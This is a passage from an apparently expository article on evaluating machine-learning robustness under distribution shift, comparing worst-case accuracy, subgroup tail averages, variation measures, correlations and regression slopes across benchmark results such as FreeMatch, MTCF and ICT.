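| Mixup | Small | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Standard | ResNet-50 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | ResNet-50 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

The noise at degree 5 is only a quarter stronger than at degree 4, but the small network with standard training lost 30 points of accuracy. ResNet-50 classified almost every digit correctly at degree 4 but barely half at degree 6. Part of each drop may come from selection, since picking the best models at degree 4 favours those that did well there by chance, but chance is unlikely to account for 30 points.

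Accuracy at degree 4 was also a poor predictor of how the methods would compare at degree 6. With ResNet-50, spectral decoupling led standard training by 0.4 points at degree 4 and by 21.7 at degree 6. With the small network, CAD led Mixup at degree 4 but trailed it by more than 10 points at degree 6.

Li and colleagues examined which parts of the images the networks relied on. The standard-trained model relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the digit's overall shape. Accuracy collapses once the details stop being informative, which the researchers call the breaking point. They found no general rule for where it lies, because it depends on the task and the kind of shift.

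Leaving levels untested is less risky within the tested range than beyond it. If an evaluator had tested only degrees 4 and 6, a straight line between them would have predicted an accuracy at degree 5 of 52.2% for the small network with standard training and 76.1% for ResNet-50. The measured values were 47.7% and 84.0%. These errors of 4.5 and 7.9 points are much smaller than the error of assuming that the accuracy at degree 4 still holds. With a limited budget, it makes sense to test the worst condition expected in use first and the intermediate levels afterwards.

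Testing only the highest level of shift or noise can miss the worst-case accuracy, because the minimum can occur at any level. For noisy digits, training on very noisy images also protected networks against milder noise. For rotated digits, training on strong rotations did not always protect against milder ones, and could reduce accuracy at the mildest rotations. On CIFAR-10 photographs altered to look poorly lit, training on the darkest version lowered accuracy on milder versions and on the clean images.

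### Later evidence

Later work mostly supports the warning. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 image classifiers on 14 realistic changes in weather and style, and found that the classifiers' ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found a similar pattern in language models. They trained over 2,000 probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal states to predict whether its answer is correct. They tested the probes on familiar data and on four increasingly unfamiliar settings, using a score where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best methods scored 0.58 on familiar data, 0.59 under the mildest shift and −0.14 in the next setting. It recovered to 0.22 and 0.25 in the last two, so its worst case was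 in the middle of the range. A measure that needs no training, the probability the language model assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57 in every setting. It plays the same role as training on labels alone does in the example curves.

The warning has limits, because a breaking point is not inevitable if enough of the image remains intact. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 experiment in which noise of ten different strengths covered only part of each image. Performance collapsed at high strengths when the noisy area was large, but stayed almost constant at every strength when it was small.

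Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. Across more than 100,000 models and 26 algorithms, they found that a model that does better on one shift tends to do better on others. However, they compared different kinds of shift, while the digits experiment varied the strength of one kind, and the tendency they found does not guarantee a minimum accuracy. They also found that several shifts at once usually do more damage than one, so the lowest accuracy over single shifts may be too optimistic for data with several problems.

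### The worst subgroup

Accuracy at the worst level of shift or noise is an average over all cases at that level, and it may be much lower for some group of people. Finding that group requires dividing the cases at that level into groups and measuring accuracy for each one.

Checking a short list of groups can miss the one where the model performs worst. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) give the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied strongly across combinations of age and race, a pattern that didn't appear when either attribute was examined alone. Li and colleagues therefore consider every subgroup that can be defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race, and that makes up at least a share α of the population.

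The worst subgroup containing a fraction α of people consists of those with the highest expected loss given their attributes. A larger subgroup would have to include people with lower expected losses. The loss in the worst subgroup is therefore the average expected loss over the worst fraction α of people. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value-at-risk.

The choice of attributes matters a great deal. If they include the whole input and the correct answer, the search simply collects the classifier's mistakes. For a classifier with accuracy a, the accuracy in the worst fraction α is then

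1 − (1 − a)/α, or 0 if α is smaller than the error rate

Worst-case accuracy can be measured as a classifier's accuracy on the subset, making up a fraction α of the test data, where it does worst. If any examples can form the subset, every classifier with overall accuracy a = 0.9 scores 0.5 at α = 0.2, so the measure adds nothing to ordinary accuracy. If the subsets are defined by age and race, the measure can distinguish a classifier whose mistakes are spread evenly from one whose mistakes fall mostly on older patients of one race.

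Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group that the user wants to protect. For example, among warfarin patients aged 50 or over, the least common racial group made up 5% of the data. A user who cannot settle on a share can instead fix the largest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the loss stays within that limit. If this α is small, even small subgroups get acceptable results.

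### Between the mean and the minimum

A tail average also works on the levels of a robustness curve. If α is 1, it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the minimum. With six equally likely levels, the example methods score as follows:

| Levels averaged | FreeMatch | MTCF | ICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.634 | 0.730 | 0.620 |
| Worst five | 0.608 | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Worst three | 0.551 | 0.711 | 0.619 |
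| Worst one | 0.440 | 0.692 | 0.618 |

FreeMatch leads ICT only in the first row, the plain mean. Dropping FreeMatch's best level puts it behind, so its lead depends on what it gains from clean data. The tail average is less sensitive than the minimum to one unlucky measurement because it spreads the weight over several levels. Unlike the minimum, it depends on how likely each level is, so it requires a distribution P over the levels. It also uses each method's own worst levels. FreeMatch's worst three are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, while ICT's include level 0.

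### The worst distribution within a set distance

A third approach is to report the highest loss among all populations within a set distance of the test data. The result depends on how the evaluator measures distance.

Worst-case accuracy equals a tail average if the distance between populations is defined as the logarithm of the largest factor by which any kind of case becomes more common. Suppose that factor can be at most five. The worst new population then consists entirely of the fifth of today's cases on which the classifier does worst, each with five times its present weight. In general, a tail average over a fraction α corresponds to a distance of log(1/α). Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out this equivalence in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*.

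### Implausible worst cases

The main objection to worst-case accuracy is that the worst case may never happen. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. Doctors mostly test people who seem ill, so the order itself helps predict disease. If testing habits can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Li, Namkoong and Xia similarly criticize sets of distributions defined by distance, which they say often suit the mathematics better than the application and are hard to interpret.

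The usual reply is to restrict which shifts count. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the user hold the distribution of some variables fixed. They examined how a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, would perform under different testing habits. Each worst-case subgroup had to keep the same mix of demographics and disease as the full sample, so only the pattern of testing could change.

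They checked the estimate against a second hospital with similar patients. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. In the first hospital's data, the worst subgroup with a 23% testing rate contained 39% of patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital roughly equalled the estimate for that subgroup, so the worst case was realistic here. However, one hospital is limited evidence, and Thams and colleagues constructed a simple example in which even the worst 20% under this method meant testing all the healthy patients and none of the sick.

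Their own solution limits the change in the testing rates directly. They add one number to the log-odds of being tested, log(p/(1 − p)), for healthy patients and another for sick patients, and set a maximum size for both. If doctors now test 10% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones, a limit of 1 in either direction allows rates from about 4% to 23% for the healthy and from 27% to 73% for the sick. A doctor can judge whether those ranges are reasonable, which is much harder with a statistical distance.

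Restricting which shifts a test includes can also change which method looks best. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compares methods for predicting gene activity. Two methods that protect against the directions of shift present in training did best when the test data shifted only in those directions, but did worse than ordinary regression when some directions were new.

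Methods that reweight existing data also cannot measure performance under conditions missing from that data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that an evaluator cannot use emergency department data to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department. The evaluator has to collect data from such conditions, or create it, and test the model on it as additional levels.

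## Variation and stability along the curve

Two methods can have the same worst-case accuracy even if one declines slowly as the level of shift or noise rises, while the other holds steady and then collapses, or dips and recovers. Jia and colleagues describe these changes in accuracy with two measures based on the slope Acc′(t), the change in accuracy per unit of level. Expected variation magnitude adds up all the changes, and variation stability shows how evenly they are spread over the levels.

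### Total movement

expected variation magnitude = ∫₀¹ |Acc′(t)| dt

The bars remove the sign of the slope, so a rise counts as much as a fall of the same size. Between two joined points the slope is constant, and multiplying its size by the width of the step gives the change in accuracy. The integral is therefore the sum of the steps, with their signs ignored:

FreeMatch's total = 0.037 + 0.058 + 0.057 + 0.003 + 0.165 = 0.320

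The same sum gives 0.080 for MTCF and 0.007 for ICT. The tables in the 2024 benchmark list the average step instead of the sum, so their values are a fifth as large as the definition implies.

FreeMatch's accuracy falls at every step, so its total is 0.760 − 0.440. For any curve that only falls, expected variation magnitude equals clean accuracy minus accuracy at level 1. This is also the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy, so the measure adds no information beyond the two end points.

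Total movement becomes informative when the curve changes direction. It equals all the rises plus all the falls, while Acc(1) − Acc(0) equals the rises minus the falls. ICT's total movement is 0.007 and its net change is +0.003, so its accuracy rose by 0.005 and fell by 0.002. Those amounts are too small to matter, but similar reasoning can show that an unpublished curve changes direction. When Jia and colleagues put grey images among the unlabelled photographs of CIFAR-10, FixMatch had a clean accuracy of 0.551 and a lowest accuracy of 0.430. If its accuracy had only fallen, its total movement would have been 0.121. It was about 0.185, so accuracy must have risen somewhere on the curve.

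Without the absolute value bars, the integral would reduce to Acc(1) − Acc(0), and a method whose accuracy collapsed and then fully recovered would score zero. The original benchmark includes the bars, as do Guo and colleagues in their later review. Total movement cannot be negative, so a negative value means that the code omitted the bars.

Adding a test level can raise the total but never lower it. On CIFAR-100, He and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.441, 0.332, 0.223, 0.219, 0.205 and 0.176 for FixMatch at the six evenly spaced levels. Accuracy falls at each step, and the total is 0.265. But at the extra level of 0.5, FixMatch scored 0.260, higher than at 0.4, and including that level raises the total to 0.339. The rise in accuracy may be real or may come from random error in the three training runs, which also adds to the total. Either way, totals from studies with different numbers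 of levels are not comparable.

### How steady the slope is

Variation stability is the variance of the slope:

variation stability = ∫₀¹ [Acc′(t) − m]² dt, where m = ∫₀¹ Acc′(t) dt

The mean slope, m, is Acc(1) − Acc(0) because the levels run from 0 to 1. FreeMatch's five slopes are −0.185, −0.290, −0.285, −0.015 and −0.825, with a mean of −0.320. Variation stability is the average squared distance of the slopes from their mean, so lower values mean a steadier slope. FreeMatch's is 0.074, with more than two thirds coming from the last step, while MTCF's is 0.0020 and ICT's is 0.00006.

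A classifier whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1 has a slope of −0.8 everywhere, so the variance is zero, which is the best possible score. By this measure it is better than ICT, whose accuracy never changes by more than 0.002 from one level to the next. Variation stability therefore measures how predictable the decline is, regardless of how large it is.

A low variation stability is still useful because it means that accuracy along the curve can be estimated from the two ends. If v is the variation stability, no point on the curve can be farther than √v/2 from the straight line between its ends. For MTCF that limit is 0.022, so anyone who knew only its two end points and its v could estimate the accuracy at every tested level to within about two percentage points. FreeMatch's limit is 0.136. The straight line between its ends gives 0.504 at level 0.8, where FreeMatch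 scored 0.605. The limit applies only to the curve formed by joining the tested points, so it doesn't rule out a collapse between two tested levels.

Jia and colleagues report that the two measures agree closely across their experiments. They conclude that robust methods change less and more predictably, and that other methods are unsafe to use because nobody can estimate their worst case. Part of the agreement between the measures follows from how they are calculated. Both are zero for a flat curve, and doubling every step doubles the total movement and quadruples the variation stability. Any collection that mixes nearly flat curves with steep ones will therefore show some agreement.

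Variation and variation stability can rank two methods differently when their accuracy changes by similar amounts. In the test with grey images, SoftMatch's accuracy fell almost linearly from 0.661 to 0.453, a larger but more even loss than FixMatch's. Its tabulated variation was slightly higher than FixMatch's (0.042 against 0.037), but its tabulated variation stability was much lower (0.009 against 0.042).

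### The effect of relabelling the levels

Total movement adds up changes in accuracy, so it does not depend on how the evaluator numbers and spaces the levels along the axis, as long as the order of the levels stays the same.

Variation stability depends on the spacing of the levels because it uses slopes, which divide each change by the width of its step. The table gives its value on four scales: the original levels; the squared levels; the estimated share of stray images in the unlabelled pool, divided by its largest value; and the share of FreeMatch's total fall that has happened by each level.

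| Scale | FreeMatch | MTCF | ICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels | 0.074 | 0.0020 | 0.00006 |
| Levels squared | 0.052 | 0.0179 | 0.00007 |
| Share of pool | 0.630 | 0.0118 | 0.00018 |
| Share of FreeMatch's fall | 0 | 0.0116 | 0.00046 |

Squaring the levels makes MTCF's value nine times as high, because its largest drop comes in the first step, which is now much narrower. The last scale is artificial, but it turns FreeMatch's curve into a straight line and makes it the most stable of the three. A scale can be chosen to do the same for any curve that falls at every step, so a comparison of variation stability is only as meaningful as the scale used.

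### Gains count as variation

Both measures treat improvements and losses alike. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained models to classify wines from a table of measurements, and mixed examples of other classes into the unlabelled data. CAFA, a method built to cope with such mismatches, had its lowest accuracy, 0.815, with none of these examples. It averaged 0.880 across the mixing levels, so the added examples seem to have helped. MTCF started at 0.971 and fell as low as 0.825.

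CAFA and MTCF had almost the same tabulated variation (0.042 and 0.041) and variation stability (0.043 and 0.045). A reader cannot tell from these four numbers which method had gained accuracy.

A simple remedy is to report the total rise and the total fall separately, without netting them. He and colleagues instead report the share of steps at which accuracy does not fall. Over their seven levels, this share is 0 for FreeMatch, 0.167 for MTCF and 0.667 for ICT. It depends on the direction of each change but not its size, so a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 0.1. For a nearly flat curve like ICT's, the share may reflect little more than chance.

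### Distance from the mean

The global magnitude of He and colleagues looks at distance from the average instead of movement:

global magnitude = ∫₀¹ |Acc(t) − mean accuracy| dt

The average of this distance over the six evenly spaced levels is 0.083 for FreeMatch, 0.019 for MTCF and 0.001 for ICT. The published values are larger because they are sums.

The standard deviation across levels is similar to global magnitude, but it squares each distance before averaging and then takes the square root. This makes it more sensitive to a single extreme level, though the two measures will usually lead to the same conclusion. The standard deviation is 0.103 for FreeMatch, 0.024 for MTCF and 0.001 for ICT.

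Neither the standard deviation nor the average distance from the mean takes account of the order of the levels. Suppose one method scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 at three levels, and another scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Both have a standard deviation of 0.094 and an average distance from the mean of 0.089, although only the first recovers completely. Their total movement differs, at 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

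*Inconstancy of finite and infinite sequences* (2009), a mathematics paper, makes a similar objection to measuring fluctuation by the mean squared distance from a fitted line. It describes two curves that might record a person's weight. One fluctuates and the other mostly grows, but both have the same mean squared distance. The paper uses "total variation" for the mean squared distance from the average, which is a variance. Mathematicians more often use the term for the sum of absolute steps, which is expected variation magnitude.

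Ignoring order is an advantage when the conditions have no natural order. He et al. used global magnitude to compare the effects of stray images from different classes, such as frogs and horses. With FreeMatch, the summed distance was 0.140 across five classes of animals and vehicles, and only 0.014 across five classes of handwritten digits. Most methods had lower values for digits, which He et al. interpreted as greater robustness to the choice of class. But FreeMatch's average accuracy was also slightly lower with digits, at 0.638 against 0.654, so the digits were slightly more harmful on average even though their effect varied less between classes.

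### The steepest fall and the steepest rise

He and colleagues pair their worst-case adjacent discrepancy, the lowest slope between neighbouring levels, with a best-case adjacent discrepancy, the highest slope. FreeMatch's highest slope is −0.015, between levels 0.6 and 0.8. This is its slowest decline, since it never improves from one level to the next.

The next table lists the measures for the six evenly spaced levels and, for comparison, for the straight-line drop from 0.9 to 0.1.

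| Measure | FreeMatch | MTCF | ICT | Straight fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected variation magnitude | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.007 | 0.800 |
| Variation stability | 0.074 | 0.0020 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| Average distance from mean | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.240 |
| Standard deviation | 0.103 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.273 |
| Lowest slope | −0.825 | −0.145 | −0.010 | −0.800 |
| Highest slope | −0.015 | −0.030 | +0.010 | −0.800 |

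FreeMatch's lowest slope is worse than the straight fall's, although FreeMatch ends at 0.440 and the straight fall ends at 0.1. The lowest slope is useful for finding where a method breaks if the evaluator also reports where it occurs. FreeMatch breaks at the far end of the range. MTCF's steepest fall is small, but it comes in the first step, where it would affect even a fairly clean pool.

Narrow steps can greatly exaggerate a slope. In another experiment, He and colleagues varied how unevenly the stray images were spread over their classes, using settings of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The accuracy of one method, Fix-A-Step, fell from 0.685 to 0.638 between the first two settings. This drop of 0.047 is less than a third of FreeMatch's last drop, but the step is only 0.01 wide, so the slope is −4.7, nearly six times as steep as FreeMatch's. Dividing by 0.01 also multiplies any random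 error in the two accuracies by 100. Reporting the drop next to the slope is safer.

Two errors in the paper could also mislead a reader. The first is in the formal definition, under which a method has local robustness δ if its worst-case discrepancy is at most δ. The inequality should point the other way, because higher values are better, as in the paper's own guide to the measures. As written, FreeMatch meets the definition at δ = −0.5 and ICT does not, even though ICT has the higher worst-case discrepancy. The second error is in the discussion of results, which gives 0.166 as the best-case discrepancy of FlexMatch, another method with an adjustable threshold. The correct value is 0.020, and 0.166 is its global magnitude, for which high values are bad.

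### A curve that turns

The three example curves hardly turn, so they are a weak test of measures designed to detect turning. An experiment from August 2026 shows more turning. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) compared nine loss functions, the penalties that a network learns to minimize, after randomly changing the labels of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the training images. One of their datasets was PathMNIST, a collection of small tissue images in nine classes.

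One of the nine was mean absolute error. It penalizes the network in proportion to the probability the network assigns to labels other than the recorded one. This penalty has an upper limit, so a single wrong label can do only limited damage. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches one. Mean absolute error should therefore tolerate wrong labels fairly well.

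Its accuracy on PathMNIST fell from 78.50% with clean labels to 48.76% with 10% of the labels wrong, then partly recovered at higher noise rates. If 40% noise is level 1, 10% is level 0.25, and the slope of the first step is about −1.19, steeper than any in the example curves.

If accuracy then climbed steadily to 65% at the highest noise rate, the loss between the end points would be 0.135, while the total movement would be 0.460. From a gap that large, a reader could infer without a plot that the curve turned sharply. An evaluator who had tested only clean labels and 40% noise would have missed the collapse.

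The numbers cannot explain why it happened. If wrong labels alone were responsible, a network trained with 40% of them should not do better than one trained with 10%. The noise rates are also far below the point, about 89% for nine classes, where random labels carry no information. Failed training is a likelier explanation, and other results in the paper support it:

- Most of the other losses kept a nearly constant accuracy on the same dataset at every noise rate, so the images and the remaining correct labels were still enough to learn from.
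- On clean DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, the network trained with mean absolute error scored 66.88%. This is exactly the share of the largest class, and Majumdar and colleagues attribute it to a network that gave the same answer for every image.
- The results on clean labels include no accuracy for mean absolute error on MNIST or CIFAR-10.
- The loss that the paper proposes had convergence problems of its own on DermaMNIST at intermediate noise rates, then reached the highest accuracy of all at 40%.

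The limit on the penalty may be part of the cause. When a network gives the recorded label a probability close to zero, a small adjustment to the network hardly changes the mean absolute error, so the examples the network has yet to learn contribute little to training. Majumdar and colleagues describe a collapse of this kind, which they call gradient starvation, in the more aggressive robust losses.

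Still, 48.76% is far above random guessing among nine classes, so the network had learned something. The paper mentions no repeat runs. Training several networks at 10% noise from different random starting points would help show whether unreliable training caused the dip. If some reached about 78% and others collapsed, unreliable training would be the cause, and the average accuracy would not represent any of the runs. If all ended near 49%, the dip would be a repeatable effect of that loss at that noise rate and would need another explanation.

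## Correlation between accuracy and level

The robust correlation coefficient of Jia and colleagues is the Pearson correlation between accuracy and level. It is negative when accuracy tends to fall as the level rises and positive when accuracy tends to rise, whereas total movement and variation stability treat gains and losses in accuracy alike. The coefficient reaches −1 or +1 only when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line.

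Statisticians call a correlation robust if a few outliers hardly affect it, and Pearson's correlation is not robust in that sense. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper on comparing measurements, warns that one or two outliers can change it severely. A high correlation between accuracy and level also does not mean that the classifier is robust.

### The formula and a misprint

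The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two quantities by the product of their standard deviations. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, its mean is 1/2 and the mean of t² is 1/3, so its variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The coefficient is then

[∫₀¹ Acc(t) t dt − ½ ∫₀¹ Acc(t) dt] / [√(1/12) × σ]

where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy over the levels, √(∫Acc² dt − (∫Acc dt)²).

The formula in the 2024 benchmark differs because of an error. In their appendix, Jia and colleagues start from the correct definition but replace ∫t dt, which is 1/2, with 1. The variance of t becomes 1/3 − 1, so the printed formula takes the square root of −2/3. Guo and colleagues repeat the error in their review.

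Even without the minus sign under the root, the formula would be wrong, because the error also changes the numerator to ∫Acc(t)(t − 1)dt. This integral cannot be positive, since t never exceeds 1, so even rising curves would appear to fall. The published tables contain many positive values, and all values lie between −1 and +1, so they evidently did not come from the printed formula.

They probably came from an ordinary correlation over the six measured points. For FreeMatch, the levels differ from their mean by −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying each difference by the accuracy at that level and adding up gives −0.2011. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.70 for the levels and 0.0639 for the accuracies, so

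FreeMatch's correlation = −0.2011 / √(0.70 × 0.0639) = −0.951

The same calculation gives −0.970 for MTCF and +0.603 for ICT. Applying the corrected integral to the curve that joins the points gives −0.970, −0.974 and +0.487. The two versions differ because the joined curve gives the end points less weight.

Jia and colleagues' tables show that they used the six-point correlation rather than the integral. If accuracy is the same at five levels and differs only at level 0 or level 1, the six-point correlation is ±0.655, while the integral gives ±0.631. The value ±0.655 appears about ten times in their tables.

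### What happened to the size

MTCF loses 0.080 in accuracy from one end of the curve to the other and FreeMatch loses 0.320, yet MTCF has the slightly worse correlation because its decline is a little closer to a straight line. Correlation divides by the standard deviation of accuracy, which removes the size of the change and leaves only how closely the points follow a line.

Published results contain more extreme cases. Jia and colleagues report a correlation of −0.977 for Pseudo Label on a tabular dataset of printed-letter measurements, although its accuracy fell by only 0.015, from 0.667 to 0.652. MTCF's accuracy fell from 0.612 to 0.270, but its correlation was −0.702. Ranking the two methods by correlation would therefore wrongly suggest that Pseudo Label was harmed more.

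ICT's accuracies differ by at most 0.003, yet their correlation with level is +0.603, which looks like a fairly strong upward trend. If ICT had scored 0.617 at level 1 instead of 0.621, the correlation would have been −0.167.

The correlation is undefined for a perfectly flat curve, because the curve's covariance with the level and its standard deviation are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. This is why the benchmark's tables have a dash for training on labels alone and for methods whose accuracy did not change. Anyone who averages correlations over several datasets has to decide how to handle these dashes, since treating them as missing would leave out a method's steadiest results.

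A correlation of 0.000 means something different from a dash. When Jia and colleagues removed columns from the unlabelled wine data, SoftMatch's accuracy fell from 0.957 on clean data to a low of 0.816, but the correlation was 0.000 because the rises and falls cancelled out.

### The regression slope

The slope of a fitted straight line keeps the size of the change. He and colleagues fit the line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total squared distance from the measured accuracies. For six evenly spaced levels, the slope is

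[5(Acc(1) − Acc(0)) + 3(Acc(0.8) − Acc(0.2)) + (Acc(0.6) − Acc(0.4))] / 7

This gives slopes of −0.287 for FreeMatch, −0.070 for MTCF and +0.002 for ICT. FreeMatch's fitted accuracy falls by 0.287 over the whole range, about four times as much as MTCF's. He and colleagues publish the same three slopes, although they also tested level 0.5. That level is the mean of the others, so adding it moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

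The correlation is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the levels and divided by the standard deviation of accuracy. The slope is more useful than the correlation for estimating how much accuracy will fall.

He and colleagues also use the slope to define robustness. A method has slope robustness δ if its slope is at least δ, and they try a cut-off of −0.020 without explaining the choice. On CIFAR-100, MTCF passes with a slope of −0.018, but its accuracy there was already so low with no stray images that it had little accuracy left to lose.

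Slopes are comparable only if the levels cover the same numerical range. He and colleagues varied how unevenly the stray images were spread over their classes, using settings from 0.01 to 0.20, and report a slope of −0.256 for FreeMatch. This is close to −0.287, but the range is only 0.19 wide, so the fitted drop in accuracy is about 0.049. A slope can also understate the drop. When they used the number of stray classes, from one to five, as the level, FixMatch's slope was only −0.056 per class, but the fitted drop over the range was 0.224. Rescaling each set of levels to run from 0 to 1 would remove both problems.

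### What a straight line misses

A fitted line describes a steady decline well and a sudden collapse badly. The table shows four invented curves.

| Accuracy at the six levels | Correlation | Slope | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.74, 0.58, 0.42, 0.26, 0.1 | −1.000 | −0.800 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | −0.655 | −0.571 | 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.655 | −0.571 | 0.18 |
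| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.42 |

The classifier in the second row works well until the last level, while the one in the third row fails at the slightest shift, yet their correlations and slopes are identical. Both lose as much accuracy as the classifier in the first row, but their slopes imply a smaller loss. For the second row, the fitted line gives an accuracy of 1.05 at level 0, which is impossible, and 0.48 at level 1, where the classifier actually scored 0.1. In the last row, the line is flat although accuracy drops by 0.8 and recovers.

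The statistician Francis Anscombe gave a famous warning of this kind in 1973. His four sets of 11 points, reproduced in Rodríguez's *The Anscombe Datasets*, have the same fitted line, y = 3 + 0.5x, and the line explains the same share of the variation in each (R² = 0.67). When plotted, one set is an ordinary scatter around a line and another is a smooth curve. In each of the other two, a single point partly or wholly determines the fitted line.

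The fitted lines for FreeMatch and ICT cross at a level of about 0.55, almost exactly where the measured curves cross. But FreeMatch's line is misleading at high levels because it spreads the steep final drop in accuracy over the whole range. It gives 0.547 at level 0.8, where FreeMatch scored 0.605, and 0.490 at level 1, where FreeMatch scored 0.440.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), a study of which network designs resist image noise, models accuracy against noise severity as a straight line plus a limited amount of curvature, but claims this only within the range of severities it tested. It calls the rate at which accuracy falls the robustness slope. As a proxy for the slope, it uses the change in a model's rank between clean and noisy images, where a negative change means that the model overtook others.

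Among the three example methods, the change from level 0 to level 1 is +1 for FreeMatch, −1 for ICT and 0 for MTCF. MTCF's change could not be positive because it was already first. The result also depends on which other models are compared, and *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* cautions against interpreting one model's value on its own.

### Rank correlations

Pearson's coefficient and the slope depend on the spacing of the levels. Squaring the levels changes FreeMatch's correlation to −0.963 and MTCF's to −0.912, which reverses their order. Rank correlations don't depend on the spacing because they use only the order of the levels and of the accuracies.

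Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It is −1 for any curve that falls at every step, however unevenly, and +1 for any curve that rises at every step. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* gives an example in which one quantity always rises with the other, but not in a straight line, so Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78, while Spearman's would be 1.

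Kendall's coefficient compares every pair of levels. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in which accuracy is higher at the higher level, minus the share in which it is lower. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains that a value of 0.60 means 80% of pairs have the same order on both variables and 20% have opposite orders. The tau-b version adjusts for ties, which matter for ICT because it scored 0.621 at three levels and 0.619 at two.

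| Measure | FreeMatch | MTCF | ICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, original levels | −0.951 | −0.970 | +0.603 |
| Pearson, levels squared | −0.963 | −0.912 | +0.466 |
| Pearson, share of pool | −0.776 | −0.924 | +0.740 |
| Spearman, any of these scales | −1 | −1 | +0.617 |
| Kendall (tau-b), any of these scales | −1 | −1 | +0.545 |
| Share of non-falling steps | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Rank correlation suits levels that are ordered categories, such as mild, moderate and severe. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats its perturbation levels this way when testing whether a language model's measured uncertainty grows as its task is perturbed. It compared several coefficients, including Pearson's and Kendall's, and found Spearman's the most reliable in its experiments. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026)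 also used Spearman's, because its hypotheses concerned whether two quantities rise together, not whether their relationship is linear.

This protection holds only if the order stays the same. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts abrupt changes during the training of image networks and correlates the count with the networks' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Pearson's coefficient was −0.838 and Spearman's −0.782. The paper notes that any other threshold for counting a change would lead to the same conclusion if it kept the networks in the same order, but a different threshold might change that order. Likewise, respacing the levels doesn't affect a rank correlation, but reordering them can, as when two people disagree about whether fog or blur is more severe. If the conditions have no order, as with stray frogs and stray horses, neither a correlation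 nor a slope is meaningful, so He and colleagues leave out the slope there.

Rank correlations discard even more information about the size of accuracy changes than Pearson's correlation does. FreeMatch and MTCF both score −1, so rank correlations can't distinguish them. A rank correlation can also have the wrong sign for practical purposes. Suppose a classifier scores 0.80 on clean data, 0.40 at the first level of shift, and then 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44. Ten of the 15 pairs rise and five fall, so Kendall's coefficient is +0.33, and Spearman's is +0.14. Pearson's is −0.58. The positive signs correctly describe most pairs of levels, but the classifier loses about half its clean accuracy at every level of shift.

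### The share of non-falling steps

An even simpler measure is the share of steps at which accuracy does not fall. The formula in He and colleagues' paper divides by the number of levels instead of the number of steps, which is one fewer. With seven levels, a flat curve would score 6/7, or 0.857, but training on labels alone scores 1.000 in their table, so they evidently divided by six.

The measure compares only neighbouring levels, so it can miss a large loss even more easily than Kendall's coefficient. The classifier that drops to 0.40 and then rises to 0.44 scores 0.8, the same as ICT. The measure is also sensitive to the choice of levels. MTCF's share is 0 over the six evenly spaced levels, but adding level 0.5 raises it to 0.167 because accuracy was 0.002 lower there than at 0.6. The same reversal changes Spearman's coefficient from −1 to −0.964 and Kendall's from −1 to −0.905, since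 one of the 21 pairs now rises.

### Reading the direction beside the size

The sign of the correlation shows whether accuracy tends to rise or fall as the level increases. In the wine experiment, total movement and variation stability did not distinguish CAFA from MTCF, but CAFA's correlation was +0.779 and MTCF's was −0.853, so CAFA tended to gain accuracy while MTCF tended to lose it.

The sign of the correlation is worth interpreting only if the change in accuracy is large enough to matter. The slope measures that change directly. If a paper reports no slope, the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy shows the size of a loss, but not of a gain. With only six data points, even a strong correlation can arise by chance.

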